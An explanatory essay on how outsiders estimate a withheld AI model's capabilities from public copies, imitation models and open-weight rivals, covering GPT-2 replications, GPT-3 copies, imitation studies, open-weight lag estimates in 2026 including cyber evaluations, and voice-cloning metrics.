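# Judging a Withheld AI Model by Its Public Copies: Performance Gaps, Weak Tests and Exaggerated Claims

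## Withheld models and what people test in their place

AI developers usually release a new model soon after they announce it, either as an online service or as a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model's code needs to do anything useful. A withheld model is one that its developer has described or demonstrated while keeping the weights, and often all access, from the public. Outsiders who want to know what such a model can do have to test a substitute. They may write a copy from the published description, train a small model on the withheld model's answers, or give the same task to a publicly available model. People then use the results to draw conclusions about the withheld model.

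GPT-2 shows how judging a withheld model by a public copy can go wrong. In February 2019 the laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. That June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who posted his code as ConnorJL, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a copy of the same size, and he put samples of its writing online. Plenty of people already suspected that OpenAI had invented the danger. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a theory that OpenAI had withheld the model for the sake of hype, meaning a public claim that goes beyond the evidence. Poor samples from Leahy's copy would not confirm that suspicion. In an *Addendum* he reported that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's, that the samples came from a version only about halfway through training,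 and that he had let training text leak into his test text.

The reverse case came later the same year, when two master's students at Brown University trained their own full-size copy for about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Its test scores were close to OpenAI's on most datasets. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that it was not. This is a stronger argument than the first one because a working copy proves that copying is possible, but it does not show that withholding is pointless. The scores measured how well each model predicts the next word, and two models can score the same without being equally useful to a propagandist. OpenAI had also said from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results. It wanted to limit who did so first and give the field time for discussion, so a copy made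 months later does not show that the plan failed.

Both conclusions skip steps, because a test score reflects one particular set-up, while a capability is what a model can do when set up well. Testers try to draw out that ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and tuning, a process called elicitation. If they do this badly, an able model gets a low score, which is an elicitation failure. Developers run into this too. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic admitted in the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview that it had caught some oversights late, and that these could have led it to underestimate its models' capabilities.

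The performance gap is the difference between the original model's score and the substitute's on the same test under the same conditions. While the original is withheld, outsiders can work out this gap only if the developer has published the original's scores on a test they can rerun on the substitute, or agrees to help.

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Capability is one input, which Anthropic combines with threat models (accounts of who might do what damage, and how) and the safeguards in place. When OpenAI decided in May 2019 to release a mid-sized GPT-2, it also weighed how easy the model was to use, how much work a human would still have to do, and how soon others would build the same thing. Public copies can therefore affect the estimate directly through marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people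 can already do with existing tools. If a public model is already good enough for a harmful use, releasing another adds little risk of that use, however capable the other model is.

### Who withheld what, and for what stated reason

Companies also withhold AI models and related materials for reasons less publicized than fear of misuse. Synced (2019), reporting on GPT-2, noted that technology companies sometimes withhold code and data for purely commercial reasons. Legal and political exposure is another plausible motive, though developers rarely announce it. On 6 June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers and that leaked online within days. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that the company's vetting and safeguards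 appeared minimal. Ten days later Meta announced a speech model but did not release it. Meta did not mention the letter, and the timing does not prove a connection, but a company under political scrutiny has reasons for caution beyond the harm its model might cause.

Since motives mix and outsiders can't inspect them, the place to start is what each developer wrote at the time.

On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI said it would withhold the full model's 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters), the dataset and the training code. It attributed the decision to "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam.

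*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes Microsoft's VALL-E, which dates from January 2023 and turns text into speech in a person's voice, using a three-second recording of that person. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page offers the work "for research demonstration purposes only". An ethics statement there says that people could misuse the model to fool voice identification or impersonate a speaker, but Microsoft did not say that this risk was why it released no model.

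Meta's speech model, Voicebox, followed on 16 June 2023. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) said Meta was not releasing the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but The Independent remarked that Meta had pointed to no specific harms.

Microsoft's stated reason for withholding VALL-E 2, which *VALL-E 2* (2024) introduced in June 2024, differed from the reason others reported. Microsoft called it "purely a research project", with no plans for a product or wider access, and repeated the list of possible misuses. Live Science reported in the headline of *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* that scientists thought it too dangerous to release. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, recorded in *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) that Microsoft had withheld the model "to mitigate misuse". That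 may have been the motive, but Microsoft had not said so. A disappointing copy of VALL-E 2 therefore can't show that Microsoft exaggerated the danger, because Microsoft did not explicitly claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Its reason was computer security. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that this skill could speed up attacks if everyone had it. "Too dangerous to release" is a fair summary of that concern, but not of the whole assessment. Retellings tend to omit a footnote in the system card stating that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic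 risks, did not require the decision. They also tend to omit Anthropic's overall conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, drew the contrast with 2019: OpenAI had acted on general precaution, reasonably at the time, over a model that turned out harmless, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in view. (Mowshowitz also called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 to start with no public release at all, which leaves out the speech models.)

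Anthropic never withheld Mythos from everyone, and the restriction didn't last long. About 50 organisations had access from the start, first on free credits and then at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. The two share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who tried to learn about Mythos by giving Fable 5 a hacking task at its launch may therefore have been grading Opus 4.8.

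### What outsiders still get to see

Developers who withhold a model usually release a paper, some samples or a demonstration, and these vary widely in how much outsiders can check.

OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and sample texts it had picked by hand. OpenAI said that a good sample took a few tries, and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. Microsoft and Meta put audio clips online, but listeners could judge only those clips. Meta's paper, *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), went further by giving the training objective in equations, the type of network and the amount of training audio, so a skilled team had specific details to build from.

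Anthropic published no such recipe for Mythos. It described the training data only in general terms and has not published the architecture, which is how the network's parts connect. It offered demonstrations instead. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explained a few of the flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, in enough detail for an expert to check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the team kept those secret and published hashes for some of them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, readers have to take the claim on trust, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify.

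In February 2019, the digital-rights group EFF complained about developers who hint at dangers without giving evidence for them. The complaint is fair. Having little public evidence is a reason to be less confident in a claim, but failing to find the danger in a weak substitute is not evidence that the claim is false.

### Five kinds of substitute

A reimplementation is new code that outsiders write from a published description and usually train on their own data. Reimplementations range from a few files of code to a full-size trained model, and it matters a lot which one someone has tested.

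Code without trained weights is the least informative substitute, and OpenMythos is the standard example. According to a record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the programmer Kye Gomez had it online by 18 April 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's announcement. On the *OpenMythos* page at PyPI, a public library of Python software, Gomez calls it a "theoretical reconstruction" based on published research and speculation, and says it has no link to Anthropic.

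The guess is specific enough to explain. An ordinary language model passes text through a tall stack of different layers, once each. Gomez supposes that Mythos has a few layers at the start, a few at the end, and in between a block through which the data pass again and again. At each pass the code updates the model's working state *h* by the rule

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)

where *e* is the encoded input, fed in afresh every time so that the model does not drift away from the question, and A and B are quantities that the model learns. If A can stretch the state instead of shrinking it, the state may grow with every pass and training collapses, so the code forces A to shrink it. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it behaves this way. That is a finding about looped networks. Whether Mythos is one, nobody outside Anthropic can tell from running it.

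OpenMythos does not contain a trained model to test. Its smallest version has about a billion parameters, which would take up about two gigabytes at two bytes each, but the package files are around 40 kilobytes. A user who installs it and asks for text gets gibberish, because the parameters are random numbers. Gomez supplies a script for training a larger version on public web pages, but testing the resulting model would only test Gomez's guess at Mythos's design, trained on different data and at an unknown fraction of Mythos's scale. So OpenMythos is no evidence of what Mythos can do, and it does not show that outsiders have rebuilt Mythos.

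A small retraining on little data at least produces a model that works. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published a way to train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. An earlier hobbyist, bkkaggle (2020), in *Part 1*, trained a model of that size for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI had and came fairly close to OpenAI's score. These results show that the method works and has become cheap, but not what it would cost to train the model OpenAI withheld. That model was twelve times larger than the smallest one, which OpenAI had released on the first day. For speech models, the size of a retraining depends on the hours of audio used. Le and colleagues trained Voicebox on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, at a time when most speech models learned from tens or hundreds of hours. A copy of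 Voicebox trained on 500 hours is a small retraining, even if its code matches the original exactly.

Retraining a model near its original scale comes closest to showing whether outsiders can build it, though a failed attempt is hard to interpret. Leahy and the Brown students both trained GPT-2 at its full 1.5 billion parameters, within months of each other. Leahy's copy performed far worse than the original, while the students' copy came close to it. Leahy's result alone would have made GPT-2 seem harder to copy than it was. But a single success, if properly measured, proves that copying is possible. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

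The makers of an imitation model collect answers from a stronger model and train a weaker one to answer in the same way. One upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face is named *Mythos weights*, but it contains Qwythos-9B, not a leaked copy of Mythos. A company called Empero built Qwythos, which has nine billion parameters, on the public model Qwen. Empero says it trained the model on over 500 million tokens of output from Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, with step-by-step reasoning generated by its own tool. If so, the reasoning in the training data was not Claude's. A test of Qwythos can show how much of Claude's manner, and perhaps of its skill, a small model picks up. A bad result does not put an upper limit on Mythos's ability, and a good imitation of tone may hide a large gap in ability between the two models.

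Researchers can also give a different model the same task, without trying to reproduce the withheld model's design. A rediscovery test takes problems that the withheld model has solved and checks whether other models solve them too. Outsiders soon ran such tests on the Mythos bugs. Carlini and colleagues had already made a similar comparison between Mythos and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, on turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Rediscovery tests bear directly on marginal risk, because if an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, does the same work, then withholding protects less than it seems to. This holds only if the work really is the same, and searching a whole program for an unknown flaw is much harder than recognising one in a passage that somebody has already picked out.

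### What a copyist usually lacks

Leahy and the Brown students followed OpenAI's paper as closely as they could, and both wrote down where it left them guessing.

Neither the Brown students nor Leahy had access to OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had collected web pages from Reddit links with a score of at least three. The Brown students gathered links in a similar way but required a score of more than three, and Leahy's links came from a later period. They also lacked OpenAI's rules for cleaning the text. Gokaslan and colleagues removed every document shorter than 128 tokens because they thought short documents tended to be poor. When OpenAI later published a sample of its data, they found documents as short as 40 tokens. They had written to OpenAI's researchers several times but failed to clear up details of the model and its evaluation.

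Anyone copying a withheld model must also choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of text. Gokaslan and colleagues borrowed most of theirs from Grover, a similar model whose code was public. Leahy had to guess how OpenAI changed the size of the corrections over time and how it used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. He also replaced the optimizer, the procedure that computes the corrections, because OpenAI's would not fit in his machines' memory. Any of these choices might have made his model worse. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed his model's weaker performance on his training set-up and hyperparameters.

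Length of training is easy to overlook because a half-trained model runs as smoothly as a finished one. Bkkaggle stated how far the training had gone, but Leahy's first readers did not know that the samples they saw came from a model halfway through training.

Besides details of training, a copyist may lack the procedure the developer used to generate output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure then picks one. OpenAI drew its GPT-2 samples only from the most likely tokens at each step, and a different rule would have produced different prose from the same weights. VALL-E sometimes got stuck repeating itself. For VALL-E 2, Microsoft changed the picking procedure to take account of recent repetitions, which eliminated the endless loops. A listener who heard a copy of VALL-E get stuck could easily have blamed the model for a fault in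 the picking procedure.

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. The model first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies then worked through the files, running the program to test suspected flaws, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and mattered. They ran this process on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

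## Measuring the gap in language models

Testers of language models usually start with a measurement that needs no judge and no exam questions. They take a text the model has never seen, feed it in piece by piece, and record how much probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

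perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

H is the average surprise per token, in bits. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half. The surprises are one bit and three bits, which average two bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model did as well as one that narrowed every choice to four equally likely tokens. Programmers often use natural logarithms instead and call the average the loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the same perplexity.

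Every doubling of perplexity adds one bit to the average loss per prediction, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200, so the ratio between two scores is more informative than the difference. The scores are comparable only if both models read the same text and the tester counts the same units. A model that splits words into smaller pieces makes more predictions, but easier ones, and gets a lower perplexity per piece without being better at English.

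### Two copies of GPT-2

With help from OpenAI, Connor Leahy eventually scored his copy properly on three public tests, and his *Addendum* gives the results beside OpenAI's. WikiText2 is made up of Wikipedia articles, and PTB is mostly newspaper text. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only by following the whole passage.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Ratio | Gap in bits per predicted unit |
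|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 | 3.7 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

These gaps are large. On LAMBADA, the original typically gave the right word a probability of about 12%, while the copy gave it a little under 1%. The gap also depends heavily on the test. Someone who quoted only WikiText2 would have reported a gap one third the size of the one on LAMBADA.

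Leahy did not expect this because, by his own account, he never took the time to evaluate the model. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and code close to the paper, so he assumed his model was equally good. His measurements would have misled him anyway, because test text had leaked into the training text and he used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. In his technical post, written as ConnorJL, he said he saw little reason to set test text aside. He trained on every long document he had, and left out some of the short ones only because he forgot to include them. Such a leak makes a model look better than it is, because it was trained on some of the test text. The leak therefore can't explain the poor scores in the table, though it may have helped to hide the model's weakness.

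In the technical post, Leahy also described the smallest model he had trained as "a weaker version of 117M", meaning OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, whose weights anyone could download. This could have warned readers about the larger model, because a recipe that produces a weak small model will probably produce a weak large one. Whenever a developer has released a smaller version, a copyist can check a recipe with little compute by training that size first and comparing it with the original.

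Once he had the numbers, Leahy doubted that his full-size model was even as dangerous as the much smaller 117M model at generating text. He still did not conclude that it was harmless, because he thought he had found the faults in his set-up and that they were easy to fix. He also thought somebody could build a stronger model with much less computing by training his weights further than by starting from scratch, an advantage that perplexity scores don't measure.

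For the Brown University copy, Gokaslan and colleagues reported "similar perplexities over most datasets". They were more careful than Leahy about leaks, and removed Wikipedia pages from their training text because several of the usual tests draw on Wikipedia. In one sample they printed, the model was given an opening against recycling. Its output starts with an argument that recycling wastes time and money, moves to concern about plastic in the oceans, and ends with a call to join a recycling network. Perplexity barely reflects a reversal that takes several hundred words, because it is an average over single tokens.

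Google's research programme supplied the students' $50,000 worth of computing. It had also supplied Leahy's, and he spent only €600–800 of his own money. Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in January 2026, put the cost of OpenAI's original training run at about $43,000, so the Brown copy cost roughly as much. He also reported that he could now beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a metric that combines 22 evaluations, in about three hours for about $73.

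### Equal loss, unequal models

A copy that reaches the original's score may still be a worse model. Giles Thomas, a programmer who trains small language models at home, found this with his copies of the smallest GPT-2. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) tries to explain why those copies were worse than OpenAI's weights at following instructions, even when they predicted text better. Thomas could see the problem only because OpenAI had released its weights, so he could run any test on both the original and the copies.

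He trained most of his sixteen copies on about 3.2 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and measured each one's loss on nearly 20 million tokens held back from training. He then gave every model the same instruction tuning, a second round of training on examples of requests and good answers. He stopped training each model when its predictions on unseen examples began to get worse. Finally, another model, GPT-5.5, scored the models' answers to new requests out of 100.

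Among OpenAI's small model and Thomas's copies of it, loss was a poor guide to how well a model would answer questions. OpenAI's model had a loss of 3.50, which is a perplexity of about 33, and Thomas recorded a mark of 25.66 for it. Three of his copies had a lower loss. He then trained two more for twice as long, one on new text and one on the same text twice. Both reached a perplexity of about 28, a quarter of a bit better than OpenAI's, but their marks were 18.75 and 18.45. The best mark for any copy was 20.25. One copy, trained on educational web pages, had a perplexity of about 65 on the held-back text and a mark of 17.61, while another had a perplexity of about 31 and a mark of 17.53.

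Even the match in loss made the copies look better than they were, because the held-back text came from the same collection as most of their training text, while OpenAI had trained on different pages. Thomas pointed out that the copies were also larger, with 163 million parameters against 124 million, because OpenAI's design uses one table of numbers both to read tokens in and to write them out, while his uses a separate table for each.

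One hobbyist's marks are enough to show that OpenAI's small model beat the copies, but a bug in his evaluation code partly determined how the copies first ranked. GPT-5.5 gave slightly different marks to identical answers on different runs, and Thomas treats gaps of less than a point or two as noise. The bug had a larger effect. ChatGPT found it when he asked for a check of a draft of his first write-up. After he fixed it and reran everything, one copy rose from 14.66 and eleventh place to 20.72 and third. OpenAI's small model beat every copy both times, by about six points before the fix and about five after it.

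Doubling the training changed the scores by about a point, which is within the noise. Thomas also suspected that the quality of OpenAI's training pages played a part. The copies trained on educational pages fit that idea, since they followed instructions better than their loss would suggest. Whatever the cause, his results weaken the case that the Brown copy equalled GPT-2, because his unequal models also had similar perplexities.

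### Copies of GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion parameters in its largest version. OpenAI never released the weights but sold access to the model, so outsiders could test the original themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's figures.

The first well-known copies came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy helped to found. It released the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in June 2021, trained, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. On tests without worked examples, GPT-J came close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has a twenty-sixth as many parameters as the largest version. EleutherAI's next model, with 20 billion parameters, followed in February 2022. Models of GPT-3's full size came later that year, with Meta's OPT-175B in May and BLOOM, from an international collaboration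 called BigScience, in July. Copying GPT-3 therefore took about one year for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and about two for the largest.

The 20-billion-parameter model also shows that a gap can depend on how testers put the questions. A tester can ask a question without examples, or can first show the model a few solved ones in the prompt. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the model gained far more from five such examples than GPT-3 models of similar size did. A tester who gave no examples would therefore have found the copy weaker, relative to GPT-3, than a tester who gave five, even though each tester treated the two models identically. Equal conditions are necessary for a fair comparison, but they don't guarantee one, because they can suit one model better than the other.

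Comparisons from this period have other weaknesses. Some tables mixed scores reported by developers with scores measured by EleutherAI, and small differences in testing software can change a result. Also, nobody had removed every test question from the training text of GPT-3 or its copies.

Some tests were also too hard. EleutherAI's page for GPT-J later listed a score of 26.78% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where blind guessing gets 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score was 1.82%. If the original and the copy are both guessing, the test will show no gap between them, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of a perfect copy. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, GPT-J scored 67.54%, high enough for a meaningful comparison.

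### Imitation models and the people who rated them

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, outsiders began to build models that imitated it, which was cheaper than rebuilding it. Some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of imitation models to test such claims.

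The researchers started from the full-size GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Most of the training data came from conversations users had posted online: about 50,000 dialogues from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more imitation helped.

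The human test used 255 prompts and 71 crowd workers. Each worker saw two answers to the same prompt, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret because it includes ties. If workers had compared ChatGPT with itself and called 40% of the pairs equal, the figure would also have been 70%, made up of the 40% that tied plus half of the rest. With many more ties, the same 70% would mean that ChatGPT won most of the pairs that had a winner. Still, the result looked like a near match, and the team said they were surprised by how good the models seemed.

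Results were different on tests with right answers. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU, a coding test called HumanEval and a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. Training on the general ChatGPT conversations did not raise scores on any of the three, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after it. ChatGPT scored 31, so the gap widened from 11 points to 16. Adding more ChatGPT conversations did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

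The crowd workers were responding to style. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models' habits matched ChatGPT's, using a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a ceiling. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT, asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model's comparison of two machine learning methods has an overview, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but is wrong throughout. A worker who doesn't know the subject has little chance of noticing. The team also left coding questions out of the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the workers never saw one of the areas where the imitation fell short. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so using it as the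 judge did not solve the problem.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. An imitation model can therefore be poor overall and still come close to the original at one task its makers targeted. If a withheld model has one dangerous skill, an average over many subjects could hide how close a copy comes on that skill.

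Gudibande and colleagues raised some doubts about their own result. ChatGPT's training data may have contained some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead but would not explain why imitation failed to improve on plain LLaMA. They had also used only the simplest training method, copying answers, and wrote that having ChatGPT give feedback on the imitation model's own attempts might work better. Their largest model was small even for 2023. They expected imitation to work well for a developer who already has a base model as strong as the target's, so their finding is not a reason to dismiss every later imitation.

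The imitation models also picked up ChatGPT's caution. The more they were trained on its answers, the less toxic text they produced, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. A tester who sees an imitation model refuse a harmful request may just be seeing behavior copied from ChatGPT.

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

People now often express the gap in months. They find the best open-weight model, look up when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first performed as well, and count the time between. Outsiders who test an open-weight model in place of a newly withheld one are usually working with one roughly as capable as the closed models of some months earlier, so we would expect it to score lower.

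The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test is generous to the open model, which had to come out ahead in only 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

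Other counts fall in a similar range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer one. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

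p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task more than ten times as high.

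DeepSeek's own report had made the gap look much smaller. By its figures the model was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Some of the tests were ones developers could not have trained on, or at least not easily. These four show the pattern, in per cent of tasks solved:

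| Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few | 79 | 63 | 46 | not scored |

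DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 or 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the two public tests and 33 or 34 points behind on the other two. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests. But the scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model from OpenAI, fall in almost the same way. PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from middling ones, while most good models now do well on the public tests. Telling the two explanations apart would require a public and a private test of equal difficulty.

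Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. So the lag probably widens on tests that developers haven't seen, though CAISI's table can't show how much of the widening comes from tuning to the test. Epoch AI adds that its four-month estimate may also be too short because the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and a lag measured against released models leaves those out.

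Hosting an open model badly can make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines it rented itself, using the developer's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For its tests of hacking ability in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute used outside hosting companies and made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. It said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

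Even so, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at only four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models four months older. The seven-month figure came from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled there because they knew too little about hacking or because they couldn't keep track of a long task. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

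AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict whether open models would soon match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Open models did not match them at first. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that month against closed models with their safeguards switched off. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best closed models managed to run code of their own choosing using about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

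Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with one of the restricted models within months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted users in June, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The lag was about five months, or about seven counted from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it.

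## Measuring the gap in speech synthesis

A voice-cloning model takes a text and a short recording of someone speaking, and produces audio of that voice reading the text. Three seconds of recording are enough for Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's Voicebox, which the companies withheld in 2023.

VALL-E handles sound much as GPT-2 handles text. A codec, a program that compresses audio, turns each second of speech into 75 frames of eight code numbers. One network reads the text and the codes of the three-second sample, then predicts the first code of each new frame, one frame after another. A separate network fills in the other seven codes, and the codec turns the result back into sound.

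Voicebox works by filling gaps. In training, Meta's team hid most of a recording, and the network had to restore it from the remaining audio and the full transcript. It starts from random noise x₀ and moves towards the real recording x₁ in a straight line, so that at time t, which runs from 0 to 1, it should stand at

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

Leaving out a tiny constant, the network learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. To clone a voice, a user supplies the three-second sample as the surrounding audio, and the model generates the new sentence as the missing audio.

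### Three measures of a cloned voice

Word error rate measures whether the clone reads out the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the tester compares the transcript with the text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the text

A lower error rate is better, but even real speech doesn't score zero, because the recogniser makes mistakes of its own. Le and colleagues warn that a low rate does not guarantee good sound. Lively or noisy speech is harder to recognise, so a model that imitates an excited speaker well can score worse than one that reads flatly.

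Speaker similarity measures whether the clone sounds like the right person. A network built to tell speakers apart turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The maximum score is 1, but two real recordings of the same person score only about 0.7 on the tests most of these studies use, so a clone that reaches about 0.7 scores as well as a real recording.

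This score has two versions, and mixing them up can hide a gap. SIM-o compares the clone with the original sample. SIM-r compares the clone with a copy of the sample that the model's own codec has compressed and rebuilt, which usually gives a higher figure. Voicebox, for example, gets 0.662 on SIM-o and 0.681 on SIM-r. Le and colleagues advise against comparing SIM-r between models that rebuild sound in different ways, but VALL-E's developers had published only SIM-r.

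Researchers also ask listeners to rate from 1 to 5 how much the clone sounds like the sample, or to compare two clips and mark which sounds more natural. These ratings are comparable only within one listening test, because people judge a clip partly by the others they have just heard.

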